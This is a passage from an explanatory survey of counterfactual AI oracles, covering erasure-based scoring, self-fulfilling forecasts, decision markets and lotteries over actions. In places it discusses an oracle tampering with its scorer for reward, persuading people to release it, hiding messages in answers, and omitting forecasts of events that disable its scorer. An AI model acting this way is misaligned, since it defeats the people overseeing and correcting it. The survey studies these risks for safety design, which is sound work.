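*Save 2050* (2026) proposes scoring predictions about the middle of the century in this way, using intermediate indicators and the consensus of later forecasters in place of the actual outcomes. It compares this to futures trading, where traders settle gains and losses every day at market prices. But market prices for distant events may be inaccurate. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) simulated markets with AI models as traders, and found that lengthening the horizon from four days to two years made prices less accurate and cut participation from 74.9% to 16.9%. Paying interest on the traders' positions removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. This suggests the traders had stayed out largely because their money would be tied up, a problem people could fix before using such a market to score predictions.

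*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking forecasters on milestones 6 to 24 months away, since nobody can check their long-range forecasts directly, but notes that a good record on near questions may not carry over to distant ones. Splitting a long-range question into a chain of shorter-range ones also allows earlier scoring.

The contest's proxies mostly measured what an answer had achieved. As an alternative to counting signatures, the entrant who proposed the nuclear arms agreement suggested measuring the shift in the median forecast on a Metaculus question about nuclear accidents. The same person suggested having the oracle predict a book or screenplay that would win support for life-extension research, scored by box-office receipts or by opinion polls before and after. These figures would all be available by the deadline, but none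 closely measures the goal. A treaty that requires nothing may collect the most signatures, a film can sell tickets without changing anyone's mind about ageing, and the median forecast also moves with the news.

These scores also fail for a counterfactual oracle because nobody acts on a hidden text, which was the problem with the signature count too. After an erasure, human writers make their own film, and its receipts don't depend on the oracle's version. The oracle could instead predict what that film will earn. Or people could use the low-bandwidth design, as the entrant did in a second version. They commission several screenplays, the oracle ranks them, and the receipts of the film that gets made determine the oracle's reward.

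### Checking forecasts before they come true

A program can check immediately whether forecasts are consistent with each other, even if the events are years away. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked AI models logically related questions and calculated how much a gambler could be sure to win by betting against the answers. A model that gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% fails the check. More consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9.

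Consistency cannot replace the outcome in the reward, even though it depends only on the answers and so gives the oracle no reason to influence anyone. A forecaster that made up one detailed future and was certain of all of it would pass every consistency check. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove inconsistencies, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment but were no more accurate.

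Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got better results with newer models. Moving a forecaster's probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but lowered the Brier score by only 2.8%. Their own method lowered it by 9.3%, using a second model, trained partly on real outcomes, that read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions together. Without the reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%. Improving accuracy seems to improve consistency more readily than the reverse. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model to forecast and found that it became more consistent on most checks, for questions that run as late as 2028. It got worse on some checks involving negation.

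Judging forecasts by their written reasons is an even weaker check. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) finds that this weeds out poor forecasts but is little help in deciding which of the others to trust. Both kinds of check can help readers avoid a bad answer, but scoring an answer still requires an actual outcome.

### Sharing an erasure, and asking again

One erasure can serve many questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke add up the scores:

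R = I_E × (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ))

In an erased episode nobody reads any of the answers, so no answer can affect another's outcome, and the oracle does best by giving its best answer to each question. The Metaculus and Brier entries both have this form. The episode lasts until every question can be scored, so one ten-year question in the list would delay the rest. The scales of the scores should also be comparable. Squared errors in dollars of profit would far outweigh squared errors in probabilities, and an oracle still in training would learn mostly about profits.

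Related questions should share an erasure. If the company owner from earlier asked about profit and revenue with separate draws, an erasure might hide the profit forecast while the owner read the revenue forecast and reacted to it.

For the same reason, nobody may put the question to a second oracle after an erasure. Suppose an erasure, E₁, hides the first oracle's answer, and the owner at once asks a second oracle, which has its own 1% chance of an erasure, E₂. In 99 cases out of 100, the owner will read the second forecast and act on it. The first oracle can predict this, and its score is still open, so its best answer is 𝔼[F | E₁], the expected profit when the owner has probably read a forecast. The owner wanted 𝔼[F | E₁, E₂], the expected profit when both answers stay hidden.

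This rule is hard to keep. Rubi and Johannes expect that operators will want every question answered, and so will ask again after an erasure, perhaps in other words. An oracle's owner also can't make other owners follow the rule. In their example, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle is scored on a world in which its own forecast is hidden but people read the other's. The only forecasts that are stable for both are self-fulfilling ones, which erasure was meant to rule out.

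### Events that disable the scorer

In his entry "Pre-crime", Wei Dai proposed having a counterfactual oracle predict crimes so that the police could prevent them. After an erasure, a program would compare the predictions with a database of crimes that took place. He noted that the oracle would not predict any crime that disabled it or its scorer, and that the most serious crimes, such as releasing a dangerous AI without permission, might do that. He gave a similar warning about a proposal to have the oracle predict future news articles, saying that people who used it to look out for disasters could get a false sense of security.

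If an event destroys the scorer, the oracle gets either no score or a default score that is the same for every answer. Those episodes, like read episodes, therefore don't affect which answer earns the most reward. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack on the oracle's building, and four in five attacks would destroy the scorer. Out of 100 erased episodes, 90 have no attack, two have a failed attack, and eight end with no score. The scorer works in 92 episodes and records an attack in two of them, so the oracle's highest-scoring forecast is 2.2%. If every attack destroyed the scorer, that forecast would be zero.

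Gurkenglas suggested rewarding the oracle immediately as if an attack had happened, then correcting the reward later if the scorer was still running and no attack had come. In theory this works, because a successful attack would leave the right score in place. Wei Dai doubted that it would work for an oracle produced by machine learning, which learns only from the runs that survive. But he thought that a forecast of a *failed* attack could still serve as a warning, provided readers remember that the real danger may be much greater. In the example, someone who knew that four attacks in five succeed could work back from the forecast of 2.2% to the true 10%.

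Having scorers in several countries would let scoring continue after a local disaster such as an earthquake, but it would not help with the global catastrophes that Wei Dai most wanted to prevent.

### How long the scores take

At an erasure rate of 1%, 100 questions with a one-year horizon and separate draws yield one scored answer on average, with the score arriving a year after the question is asked. The chance of getting no scores is 37%. If the 100 questions share one draw, the average is the same, but there is a 99% chance of no scores and a 1% chance of 100 scores, all from a single year that may have been unusual. When people read the answer, the episode ends as soon as the oracle shuts down, so they can ask the next question immediately. They have to wait out the year only after an erasure.

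One scored answer is very little evidence of how good an oracle is. In spring 2026 Metaculus compared its bots and professionals on 99 questions and could not establish which were better. At an erasure rate of 1%, collecting 99 scores would take about 9,900 questions. Shorter horizons bring the scores sooner but do not reduce that number. Raising the erasure rate to 20% would reduce it to about 500, but nobody could read the 99 scored answers in time to use them. That loss is small early on, before anyone has reason to trust the oracle.

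## Choosing questions whose answers still help once they are read

Even a perfect record shows only that an oracle was right in erased episodes. People read its answers in all the others, and Armstrong warned in *Contest* that an answer about "another world, that we don't inhabit" might mean nothing to them. Before asking a question, people therefore need to estimate how much reading the answer will change the outcome, and whether a change of that size would affect what they do.

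### How far reading moves the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rorke measured this movement in an experiment with 26 made-up companies. If nobody reads a forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. If people read the forecast, investors and customers respond, and the company makes 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have made 6 and its forecast is 6, it makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It received the company's number, predicted the profit and learned only from erased episodes.

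Its error fell to zero in those episodes, but not in episodes where the forecast was read. The remaining error follows from the rule. If a company would earn a profit of b with the forecast unread, the network forecasts exactly b. When the forecast is read, the company earns 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b, so the forecast is too low by 0.3b and the squared error is 0.09b². The average of b² over the whole numbers from 0 to 25 is 5,525 / 26 = 212.5, so the mean squared error is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. More training cannot reduce this error, because the network already gives the answer that earns the most reward.

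Whether this matters depends on the decision. An investor looking for companies that will make at least 10 would misjudge only two of the 26, those with forecasts of 8 and 9, which make 10.4 and 11.7. If people read forecasts for all the companies, every profit grows by 30% and the ranking stays the same. But if they read only the forecast for a company that would have made 20, that company makes 26 and overtakes the one that would have made 25.

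Armstrong and O'Rorke call a question *top answer preserving* if the option that would be best without an answer from the oracle is still the best after the oracle answers. They devised the test for the low-bandwidth oracle, but it also suits anyone who asks a counterfactual oracle only to find the best option. They think the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where naming an unlikely possibility is enough to make it likely.

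In 2019 Armstrong simulated an oracle whose published number affects the next outcome. Each turn had a 1-in-10 chance of an erasure, which replaced the oracle's number with 0 before anything could react to it. When 0 was published, the outcome averaged 1. The oracle learned only from turns with an erasure, so it soon settled on 1, but publishing 1 gives an average outcome of 2.

An obvious remedy is to tell the oracle what happens after people read its answer, and ask again. Armstrong's formulas give the results of doing this in his simulation. In each of the first three rows of this table, the published answer is the average outcome of the previous step. The last row gives the value at which the sequence settles.

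| Published number | Average outcome | Standard deviation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 3.67 | 4.22 | 3.67 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

A published forecast of 4 is right on average, but the outcome now varies so widely that the typical error is far larger than before. Armstrong also ran a program that learned from every turn as though its forecasts had no effect, and it ended up at 4 in 69% of 1,000 runs.

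The fictional companies react more mildly. For the company with an unread profit of 6, repeated forecasts rise to 7.8, then 8.88, and eventually approach 10.5, the forecast that comes true if people read it. Heitzig proposes reporting the whole range between the unread outcome and the self-fulfilling one that repeated forecasts approach. For this company the range is 6 to 10.5, which includes 7.8, the profit if people read the first forecast. In the startup example, the range runs from 0.4 down to 0.1. If the range is narrow, reading the answer hardly changes the outcome. Calculating the range requires knowing how readers would react to answers they have never seen, and Heitzig leaves open how to find that out.

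Owners can also use a cruder check that doesn't require a model of the readers. Because answers are hidden at random, owners can record the outcomes of both erased and read episodes and compare them like the two arms of a medical trial, to estimate how much reading the answers has changed similar outcomes in the past. At an erasure rate of 1%, it takes a long time to collect enough erased episodes. A new kind of question has no past episodes to compare, so the asker has to reason from who will read the answer and what they could do about it.

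### Answers that reading cannot change

Reading an answer cannot change whether a proof is correct or whether an earthquake happens. One contest entrant proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle whether an earthquake of a given size would strike a given area within a given time. The oracle gets nothing for answering "no". For "yes", it gets 1/p − 1 if the earthquake happens and loses 1 if it does not, where p is a threshold that people choose beforehand. If the true chance is q, the expected reward for "yes" is q/p − 1, which is positive only when q is greater than p. With p at 10%, a "yes" gains 9 or loses 1, so the oracle does best to answer "yes" whenever the chance is above 10%.

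People can safely read a yes-or-no answer about whether an earthquake will happen before anyone scores it, because the answer cannot affect the earthquake. Asking how many people the earthquake will kill removes that advantage, because the death toll depends on who leaves the area, which depends on who reads the forecast.

Research findings also carry over from one world to another better than plans do. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that describes a world in which nobody can build oracles. They think a world without AI systems might still produce useful research on AI alignment, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. An erasure hides only one answer, so the world it creates is much closer to the reader's. But a plan written in that world may still rely on something the reader's response has changed.

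### Answers that people want to prove wrong

A forecast of a preventable crime or accident is useful because people can act on it and make it false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* calls such forecasts self-negating prophecies. The crime forecasts in Wei Dai's "Pre-crime" entry are an example.

Scoring a warning after people have read it would penalize the oracle when the warning works. Suppose an oracle gives a patient an 80% chance of dying this year, the doctors respond with better treatment, and the patient lives. Under squared error, the forecast scores worse than a forecast of 20% would have, although it may have saved a life. A counterfactual oracle avoids this penalty because its score comes only from patients whose doctors saw no forecast.

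But readers don't always try to prevent a bad outcome when one is forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives the example of mortality predictions, which affect mortality by changing how much healthcare people use. Doctors might treat a patient with a high predicted risk more intensively, or they might give up. A question is good only if the asker has a response ready that improves the outcome, and preferably one that does little harm if the forecast is wrong. For example, checking a bridge for cracks because of a wrong forecast does less harm than arresting someone because of one.

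When the police respond to a forecast and no crime occurs, nobody can tell whether they prevented a crime or the forecast was a false alarm. Only the erased episodes show how often predicted crimes happen, so the police should check that record before taking drastic action on a forecast. The record will lack any crime that disabled the scorer.

Acting on one warning can make the others out of date. If the police guard the bank that the oracle named, the robbers may choose one that was not on the list. The same problem affects "Plagiarize the future", the proposal to predict future news articles. Once people have prevented the disaster in Monday's paper, Friday's paper describes a week that will no longer happen. A list of separate accidents in different cities stays more accurate than a story in which each event leads to the next.

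### Answers that reading spoils

Suppose an oracle predicts that a share now worth $100 will dip to $80 in two weeks and recover to $110 by the end of the month. One investor with $1,000 can wait for the dip and buy without affecting the price. If thousands of funds read the same forecast, they will start buying before the price reaches $80, and the dip may never come. Whether the answer to a question still helps can therefore depend on how many people read it and how much they trade.

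A forecast of the price at the end of the month may stay more accurate after publication than a forecast of the price's path during the month. If the oracle has foreseen good earnings, buyers will push the price up at once, and the price may still be near the forecast a month later. Buyers lose the chance to buy cheaply, but the market price becomes more accurate. Armstrong had something like this in mind for his sample question about Google, which he thought could eventually help remove noise from the stock market.

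People may trade on a trusted oracle's forecast even when it is mistaken, and so make it come true. Rubi and Johannes give a similar example from prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one makes people suspect a hidden flaw, so either can influence whether anyone contacts them.

People can often avoid the problem by asking about something that readers are less able to affect. If investors read an estimate of the sales a company has already made this quarter, the estimate will not change those sales, although it will change the share price. If the asker needs a prediction of the price itself, they can keep the answer private and trade in small amounts.

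### Asking again after each round of preparation

An entry called "Debate prep" deals with out-of-date answers by replacing them. The oracle predicts an upcoming debate as a video, recording or transcript. The candidate uses the prediction to prepare, and the team then asks for a new one. They repeat this until the candidate consistently wins or an erasure occurs.

If the candidate stumbles over a question about taxes in the first transcript and rehearses a better answer, that transcript is out of date, because it describes a debate in which the candidate has seen no forecast. The second transcript takes the rehearsed answer into account, but not anything the candidate will learn from reading the second transcript. Each later forecast likewise leaves out the preparation it prompts. A forecast can match the real debate only when the candidate reads a winning transcript and changes nothing,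 because the debate can then go much as it would have gone if that transcript had stayed hidden.

The team may ask again after reading a transcript because that episode ended before anyone saw it. After an erasure, the team must stop asking and let the debate go ahead with whatever preparation the candidate has had. At an erasure rate of 1%, the team has about a 90% chance of getting through ten rounds without an erasure.

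One winning transcript is weak evidence, since a single interruption early in a debate can change the rest of it. The team would learn more by also asking for the probability that a named poll of viewers will declare the candidate the winner. The scheme also works only if the opponent doesn't adapt. If the opponent hears about the new tax answer, or has an oracle too, the winning transcript is out of date again. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong credited Wei Dai with an "interesting iterated Oracle idea". He may have meant this entry, but he did not specify.

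### Delaying the answer until it is needed

Another entrant proposed an oracle that says nothing until the moment when its message would be most useful. People choose the length of the episode, T, and a list of possible messages, which may contain just one alert. The oracle picks a message, m₀, and a time before T, t₀. Unless there is an erasure, a program delivers the message at t₀. After an erasure no message arrives, and at the end of the episode people enter the message they wish they had received, m\*, and the time at which they wish they had received it, t\*. The reward in an erased episode is

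R = −(t\* − t₀)² if m₀ = m\*, and −∞ otherwise.

Nobody finds out about an erasure until the episode is over. Until t₀, people have heard nothing whether or not an erasure has happened, so events before the alert match those in the erased world. The entrant's main example is a research programme that may start to produce worthless or dangerous results. A warning on the first day could change the whole programme, and the researchers might lose its useful early results. With a delayed alert, they keep those results and stop when the alert arrives.

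The exact form of the reward affects when the oracle sends its alert. With a single possible message, the rule is ordinary squared error, so the oracle does best by choosing the expected value of t\*. Suppose a 100-week programme has a 30% chance of turning dangerous in week 20, and people will enter week 100 if nothing goes wrong. The oracle then does best by choosing week 76 (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100), which is more than a year too late if the danger is real. A rule that penalises each week of lateness nine times as heavily as a week of earliness would make week 20 the best choice, but the alert would be a false alarm in 70% of cases. The entrant also suggested letting the oracle watch events until it sends the message, which could help it distinguish the two cases.

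The infinite penalty causes a different problem. If the oracle thinks either of two messages could be m\*, every choice has an expected reward of −∞, so the rule gives it no reason to prefer the likelier message or a better time. A large but finite penalty would avoid this.

The entrant acknowledged that the scheme works only if people recognise dangerous results by the end of the episode and are still in contact with the oracle. A default entry offers some protection, because the scorer uses the very start as the desired alert time unless people enter something else. If the oracle predicts an accident that will leave nobody able to enter a time, it therefore scores best by sending the alert at once, provided the scorer survives. People must also avoid asking another oracle the same question before the alert arrives, because they cannot know whether they are in an erased episode. In an erased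 episode, the researchers take the silence as reassurance and carry on into the danger, so the scheme suits only dangers that they can tolerate meeting occasionally.

The entrant's other example combines the alert with a forecast that gradually becomes less accurate after people read it. One counterfactual oracle predicts a series of share prices, and its owners start to trade on them. A second oracle predicts when those trades will have made the rest of the series too inaccurate to use. When the alert arrives, the owners discard the remaining prices or ask for a new series.

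## Asking what would happen if we took an action

People who consult an oracle often want to know what would happen if they took a particular action. This is a *conditional question*. For example, a doctor might ask whether a new treatment will work before deciding whether to give it. But a counterfactual oracle earns reward only in erased episodes, where the doctor gets no answer, so it predicts what happens in those episodes. Without an answer, the doctor may give the usual treatment, and the oracle's prediction would then describe the results of that treatment instead of the new one.

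Suppose 80% of patients would recover with the new treatment and 50% with the usual one. If the doctor gives the usual treatment after every erasure, the oracle's best answer to "will this patient recover?" is 50%, which gives no information about the new treatment. If the doctor gives the new treatment after three erasures in ten, the best answer is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%, which is wrong for both treatments.

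The scorer could ignore the erased episodes in which the doctor gave the usual treatment. The answer would then be about the new treatment, but only for the kind of patient who gets it. If the doctor gives the new treatment only to the sickest patients and 40% of them recover, the best answer is 40%.

The answer becomes useful if the doctor gives the new treatment after every erasure. The oracle's best answer is then 80%, and the doctor can still choose either treatment in episodes where the answer is read. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* points out that what people do after an erasure determines what the oracle answers in those episodes.

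Wei Dai used this method in an entry to *Contest*. People ask, "What would happen if the next action is X?" After an erasure, they do X and record the consequences or have a committee score them numerically. In another of his entries, the action is sending a message to a hacking or phishing target. After an erasure, the system sends the message, and the target's response becomes the ground truth. He thought this was safer than training an AI to hack by trial and error, because people would write the messages and could avoid harmful ones.

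The drawback is that people must sometimes take an action without seeing the oracle's forecast, even if it would have warned them against it. At an erasure rate of 1%, the chance of this is 1% for a single question. If people ask about 100 actions in turn, with a separate draw for each, the chance that they will have to take at least one of them this way is 63%. People can't use this method for actions that are too dangerous to try. A government that asks what would happen if it attacked a neighbour has to be willing to attack after an erasure. If the oracle predicts that the government will back out, it has no reason to give one answer rather than another.

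### A lottery among the actions

Asking about all the actions at once, with a single erasure draw, brings the risk back down to 1 in 100:

1. People list the actions and give each one a chance in a lottery.
2. The oracle stores a forecast for every action, and the erasure draw takes place.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward, and people read the forecasts and take whichever action they prefer.
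4. After an erasure, the lottery picks an action, and people carry it out as they would if they had chosen it themselves.
5. At the deadline, a program measures the outcome, scores the forecast for that action and ignores the others.

With two treatments, the lottery can be a coin toss. The result doesn't depend on how sick the patient is, so the oracle's best answers are 80% for the new treatment and 50% for the usual one. Each erased episode is like one patient's part in a randomised trial, and it raises the same ethical question of whether it is acceptable to choose a patient's treatment by chance. This is easiest to defend when doctors don't know which treatment is better.

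Write dₐ for the chance that the lottery picks action a, oₐ for the oracle's forecast for that action, and Fₐ for the outcome if people take it. The oracle's expected reward is

𝔼[R] = P(E) × (d₁ × 𝔼[S(F₁, o₁)] + d₂ × 𝔼[S(F₂, o₂)] + …)

Each forecast appears in only one term, so the oracle does best by making every forecast as good as it can. If an action has no chance of being picked in the lottery, its term is zero and the oracle can forecast anything for it.

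### Why every action needs a chance

Economists have studied the same problem in *decision markets*, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each possible action, a decision maker reads the final forecasts and picks an action, and the market cancels all bets on the other actions.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can reward a lie. A company wants to invest in solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast. If this trader only corrects the solar figure, the company picks wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader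 also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company picks solar. The trader then expects a payment of 2/9 for correcting the solar figure, and the company has made the worse investment.

Othman and Sandholm described this problem in 2010 and showed that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts if the decision maker always picks the action that looks best. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues prove more generally that a scoring rule can make honesty the only best policy if and only if every action always has some chance of being taken.

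Every action needs some chance of being taken. Suppose two traders disagree only about an action that the company will never take. Nobody will find out which of them is right, so any given report has the same expected score for both. The report that scores best for one therefore also scores best for the other, but it can't be an honest statement of what both believe.

If every action does have a chance, the decision maker can take any strictly proper scoring rule and divide the score by the chance of the action taken:

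score = S(Fₐ, oₐ) / dₐ

An action with a 10% chance then counts ten times as much when it is taken. On average, traders earn what they would if the company could try every action and score every forecast. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each student's test. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the rest unless the assistant gives the unlikely questions more weight.

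Suppose the company now picks the investment that looks better 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. An honest trader expects to gain 0.1 × (2/9) / 0.1 = 0.22 for correcting the solar figure. A trader who also claims that wind has no chance still expects to gain 0.22 on solar but loses 0.32 on the wind forecast, for a total of −0.10. The lie makes the company more likely to pick solar, but that no longer helps the trader, because the payoff is divided by the chance of that pick.

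This solution has two drawbacks. The decision maker must sometimes take an action other than the one with the best forecast. The possible payout also grows as an action's chance of being chosen shrinks. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the market multiplies the score by 1,000.

A counterfactual oracle avoids the first drawback in episodes where the owner reads the forecasts, because the owner always takes the best-looking action. The owner uses the lottery only after an erasure, when the forecasts are hidden. The lottery therefore can't depend on the forecasts, and the oracle can't steer it. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* notes that an ordinary strictly proper rule is enough when the chances are fixed in this way, so there is no need to divide the scores if the oracle forecasts every action.

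People who only want to know what to do could ask for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker who wants the highest expected value can reward a single adviser so that an honest recommendation is best for the adviser, without any lottery. Wei Dai's entry "Consequentialist" does much the same with a low-bandwidth oracle. The oracle picks an action from a list, people take it, and judges later reward the oracle for how good the consequences were. But people get no forecasts for the other actions, and the oracle gains from any result that looks good to the judges, whether or not it is good.

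### Choosing one project out of a million

In *Contest*, Armstrong imagines a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder promises that after an erasure they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. The funder then asks the counterfactual oracle which team would most consistently outperform a random rival.

Suppose the oracle gets 1 point if the lottery draws the team it named and that team does better than its rival, and 0 otherwise. The table compares the full list with a shortlist of 20, at an erasure rate of 1%.

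| | A million projects | 20 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of drawing the named team after an erasure | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of drawing it, per question asked | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Extra expected reward for naming a team that wins 90% of the time instead of 50% | 0.000000008 | 0.0004 |

In theory, even the smallest difference makes the best team the best answer, but in practice an oracle cannot learn from a reward it almost never receives. A very small reward for a good answer also makes other incentives more important. An answer that gave the oracle even a one-in-a-million chance of tampering with the scorer and awarding itself a point would be worth over a hundred times as much as naming the better team out of a million.

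The lottery also costs money, $200,000 per erasure if each of the two teams gets $100,000. With the shortlist, it takes ten erasures on average, or $2 million, to test a named team once. With a million projects, it takes 500,000 erasures, or $100 billion. Some of that money pays for useful work, but much less of it does if the funder draws from a million unscreened proposals. Two teams drawn from a shortlist that has passed an ordinary review may be about as good as those the funder would have chosen without an oracle.

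An erasure is supposed to prevent the oracle's answer from affecting the world before the scorer has finished. A seemingly simpler design would allow this, because a program would tell the funder to support the named team and a random rival, without revealing which is which.

A better solution is to ask the oracle for every project's probability of beating a random rival. The scorer can then check the forecasts for whichever two teams the lottery draws, so every erasure provides some feedback. An oracle that learns from descriptions of the projects may be able to apply that feedback to projects the lottery did not draw. In episodes where the answer is read, a program can sort the forecasts and show the funder only the top name. A choice from a million names conveys about 20 bits, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

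The contest entry that ranked a million experiments had the same advantage, because any three experiments could test the ranking. A random ranking would put the three in the judges' order one time in six. The entrant also noted that people could carry out the three experiments before switching the oracle on, provided they could keep the results from it, so nobody would have to wait for the score.

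A funder who still wants the oracle to name a single team may prefer to give promising teams a better chance in the lottery. In that case, each score does need to be divided by the team's chance of being drawn. Suppose team A would win 90% of its comparisons and has a 2% chance of being drawn, while team B would win 60% and has a 10% chance. Without the division, naming A after an erasure scores 0.018 on average and naming B scores 0.06, so the oracle does best to name the weaker team. With it, the averages become 0.9 and 0.6, so the oracle does best to name A.

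### A lottery over texts

One entrant proposed using a lottery to get a written answer from the oracle. People can check whether an n-bit text is correct, but the oracle might write something that persuades them to release it. So after an erasure, a program generates a random n-bit text, and people check that text without seeing the oracle's. The oracle earns a point if the random text is correct and matches its own.

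The entrant also allowed for a probability p that the random text itself persuades people to release the oracle, and assumed that the oracle would then get full reward whatever it had written. In an erased episode, the expected reward is 1/2ⁿ + p for a correct answer and p for any other answer. A correct answer is therefore always best, and the oracle gains nothing by writing a persuasive text.

But the advantage of 1/2ⁿ is tiny. Ten characters of ordinary text take up 80 bits, and the chance of generating a particular 80-bit text is about 1 in 10²⁴. If the answer is short enough for the reward to arrive, people don't need the oracle, because they could check every possible text with the same effort. For example, there are about a million 20-bit texts, and the oracle would have to wait about a million erased episodes, on average, for a match.

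The entrant also pointed out that people may accept some wrong texts as correct. If they accept one of these more often than the real answer, the oracle does best by writing the wrong one.

Replacing the random texts with a short list of serious candidates would make the reward much larger. With 20 candidates, for example, each would have a 1-in-20 chance of being checked. But the oracle could then choose only from the list, and people would do better to check all 20 themselves unless each check takes a lot of time or money. The method therefore suits candidates such as research projects that take a year to test.

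### A conversion that ranks nothing

In another entry, sandfort, who also proposed the delayed alert, turns any low-bandwidth oracle into a counterfactual one. The oracle names an option from a list. If its answer is erased, people carry out an option picked at random. If that option matches the oracle's answer, the oracle is scored on how well the option worked out. Otherwise, it gets −∞.

With two or more options, every answer has some chance of a mismatch, so every answer has an expected reward of −∞ and the oracle has no reason to prefer a good option to a bad one. Giving 0 for a mismatch fixes this, as the table shows for three equally likely options.

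| Option named | Average score if people carry it out | Expected reward after an erasure, with −∞ for a mismatch | Expected reward after an erasure, with 0 for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −∞ | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | −∞ | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | −∞ | 0.1 |

A finite penalty would also work here, because it would lower all three expected rewards by the same amount. If the options had different chances, a penalty would favour the more likely ones, since they are mismatched less often. People should then give exactly 0 for a mismatch and divide the score for a match by the option's chance.

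The conversion was meant to avoid scoring most answers. People could ask a series of oracles for advice on making a better processor, and each would add one short answer. At the first erasure, they would stop, build a processor from the advice so far and measure its performance. At an erasure rate of 1%, a series of 50 answers has a 61% chance of finishing without an erasure. sandfort thought the combined advice would be much safer than an equally long answer from one oracle. But with ten options at each step, only one erasure in ten would test the option the oracle had named.

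### Whether AI can pick the better idea

An oracle that advises funders needs to predict which research will succeed. One contest entrant wanted an oracle to write a program that predicts, in one minute, how well a machine learning system would perform after a month of training. After an erasure, people would train the system for a month and compare its performance with the prediction.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tested a similar skill on completed research. They collected methods from public leaderboards for language-processing tasks and used an AI model to describe each method without its name or results. This gave them 11,488 pairs of ideas. For each pair, a model reads the research goal and both descriptions, then predicts which idea did better on the benchmark. They kept 869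 pairs for testing and checked the descriptions by hand.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, picked the better idea 61.1% of the time. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 77.1% after training on the other pairs. A version that also explained its choices reached 71.35%. The paper gives the small model's accuracy before training as 30% in one place and 20.13% in another. Both are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the test probably also counted other problems, such as unusable answers, as errors.

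This result is encouraging for the funder, but the task was easier than the funder's in some ways. The test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas, whereas a funder has to judge new work. Mule and colleagues also tried 705 pairs from other fields, taken from papers published in 2024 or later, and report that the skill carried over. All the ideas had produced a leaderboard result, while some of a funder's projects will produce nothing. A leaderboard also gives an exact score, which most AI safety projects lack.

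The oracle's accuracy also determines how long a funder must wait to find out whether its advice is any good. If it picks the better of two projects 77% of the time, about 20 comparisons would usually be enough to show that it is not guessing. If it is right 60% of the time, close to GPT-5's rate on the leaderboard pairs, the funder would need about 150. At an erasure rate of 1%, the funder would have to ask about 2,000 questions in the first case and 15,000 in the second. The funder could learn much sooner by starting with pairs of finished projects whose results the oracle has not seen, then using the lottery to check whether it can also judge new ones.

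## Asking for the work people would have produced

Instead of asking an oracle which project will do better, people can ask it for what a project would produce. In the questions that won the counterfactual half of Armstrong's contest, people name a piece of work and ask for the text they would have written if they had done it themselves. Suppose a team needs a report that would take a month to write:

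1. The team describes the report, and the oracle puts its prediction in the sealed store.
2. If there is no erasure, the team reads the predicted report at once and saves the month.
3. After an erasure, the team writes the report without seeing the oracle's version.
4. A program compares the two texts using a similarity measure, and the result is the oracle's reward.

The team can study the question as closely as it likes in step 3, because only the oracle's answer has to stay hidden. People can therefore produce the ground truth themselves, as long as the comparison between it and the oracle's answer is automatic.

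At an erasure rate of 1%, the team does an average of one month of work for every 100 such questions, instead of 100 months. That is less than two working hours per question. Checking the answers may take longer than this work. If the team spends a day on each report it reads, checking takes about five times as long.

Each scored training example requires a full month of the team's work, whatever the erasure rate, so an oracle that needed 500 examples would take one team about 42 years to train. The method makes sense only if the oracle has already learned most of what it needs from other data, such as the team's old reports.

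As with conditional questions, the answer depends on what people will really do after an erasure. If the team is likely to lose patience after a week, the best answer is the work it would produce in that week.

### Wei Dai's entries

Wei Dai's first entry to *Contest* asks for the best posts that will appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, during some future period. After an erasure, a machine learning model compares the predicted posts with the ones that users voted highest. Wei Dai thought this could speed up safety research considerably. He also thought it was safe, because readers would see only posts similar to ones they would have written.

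Forum members write posts anyway, so an erasure creates no extra work for them. In a read episode, they get the predicted best posts of the next three months today and can build on them. They can then ask again immediately, and the next answer will predict what people write after reading the first set. Four rounds would give them what might have been a year of posts in the time it takes to read and absorb them. At an erasure rate of 1%, there is a 96% chance that all four rounds avoid erasure.

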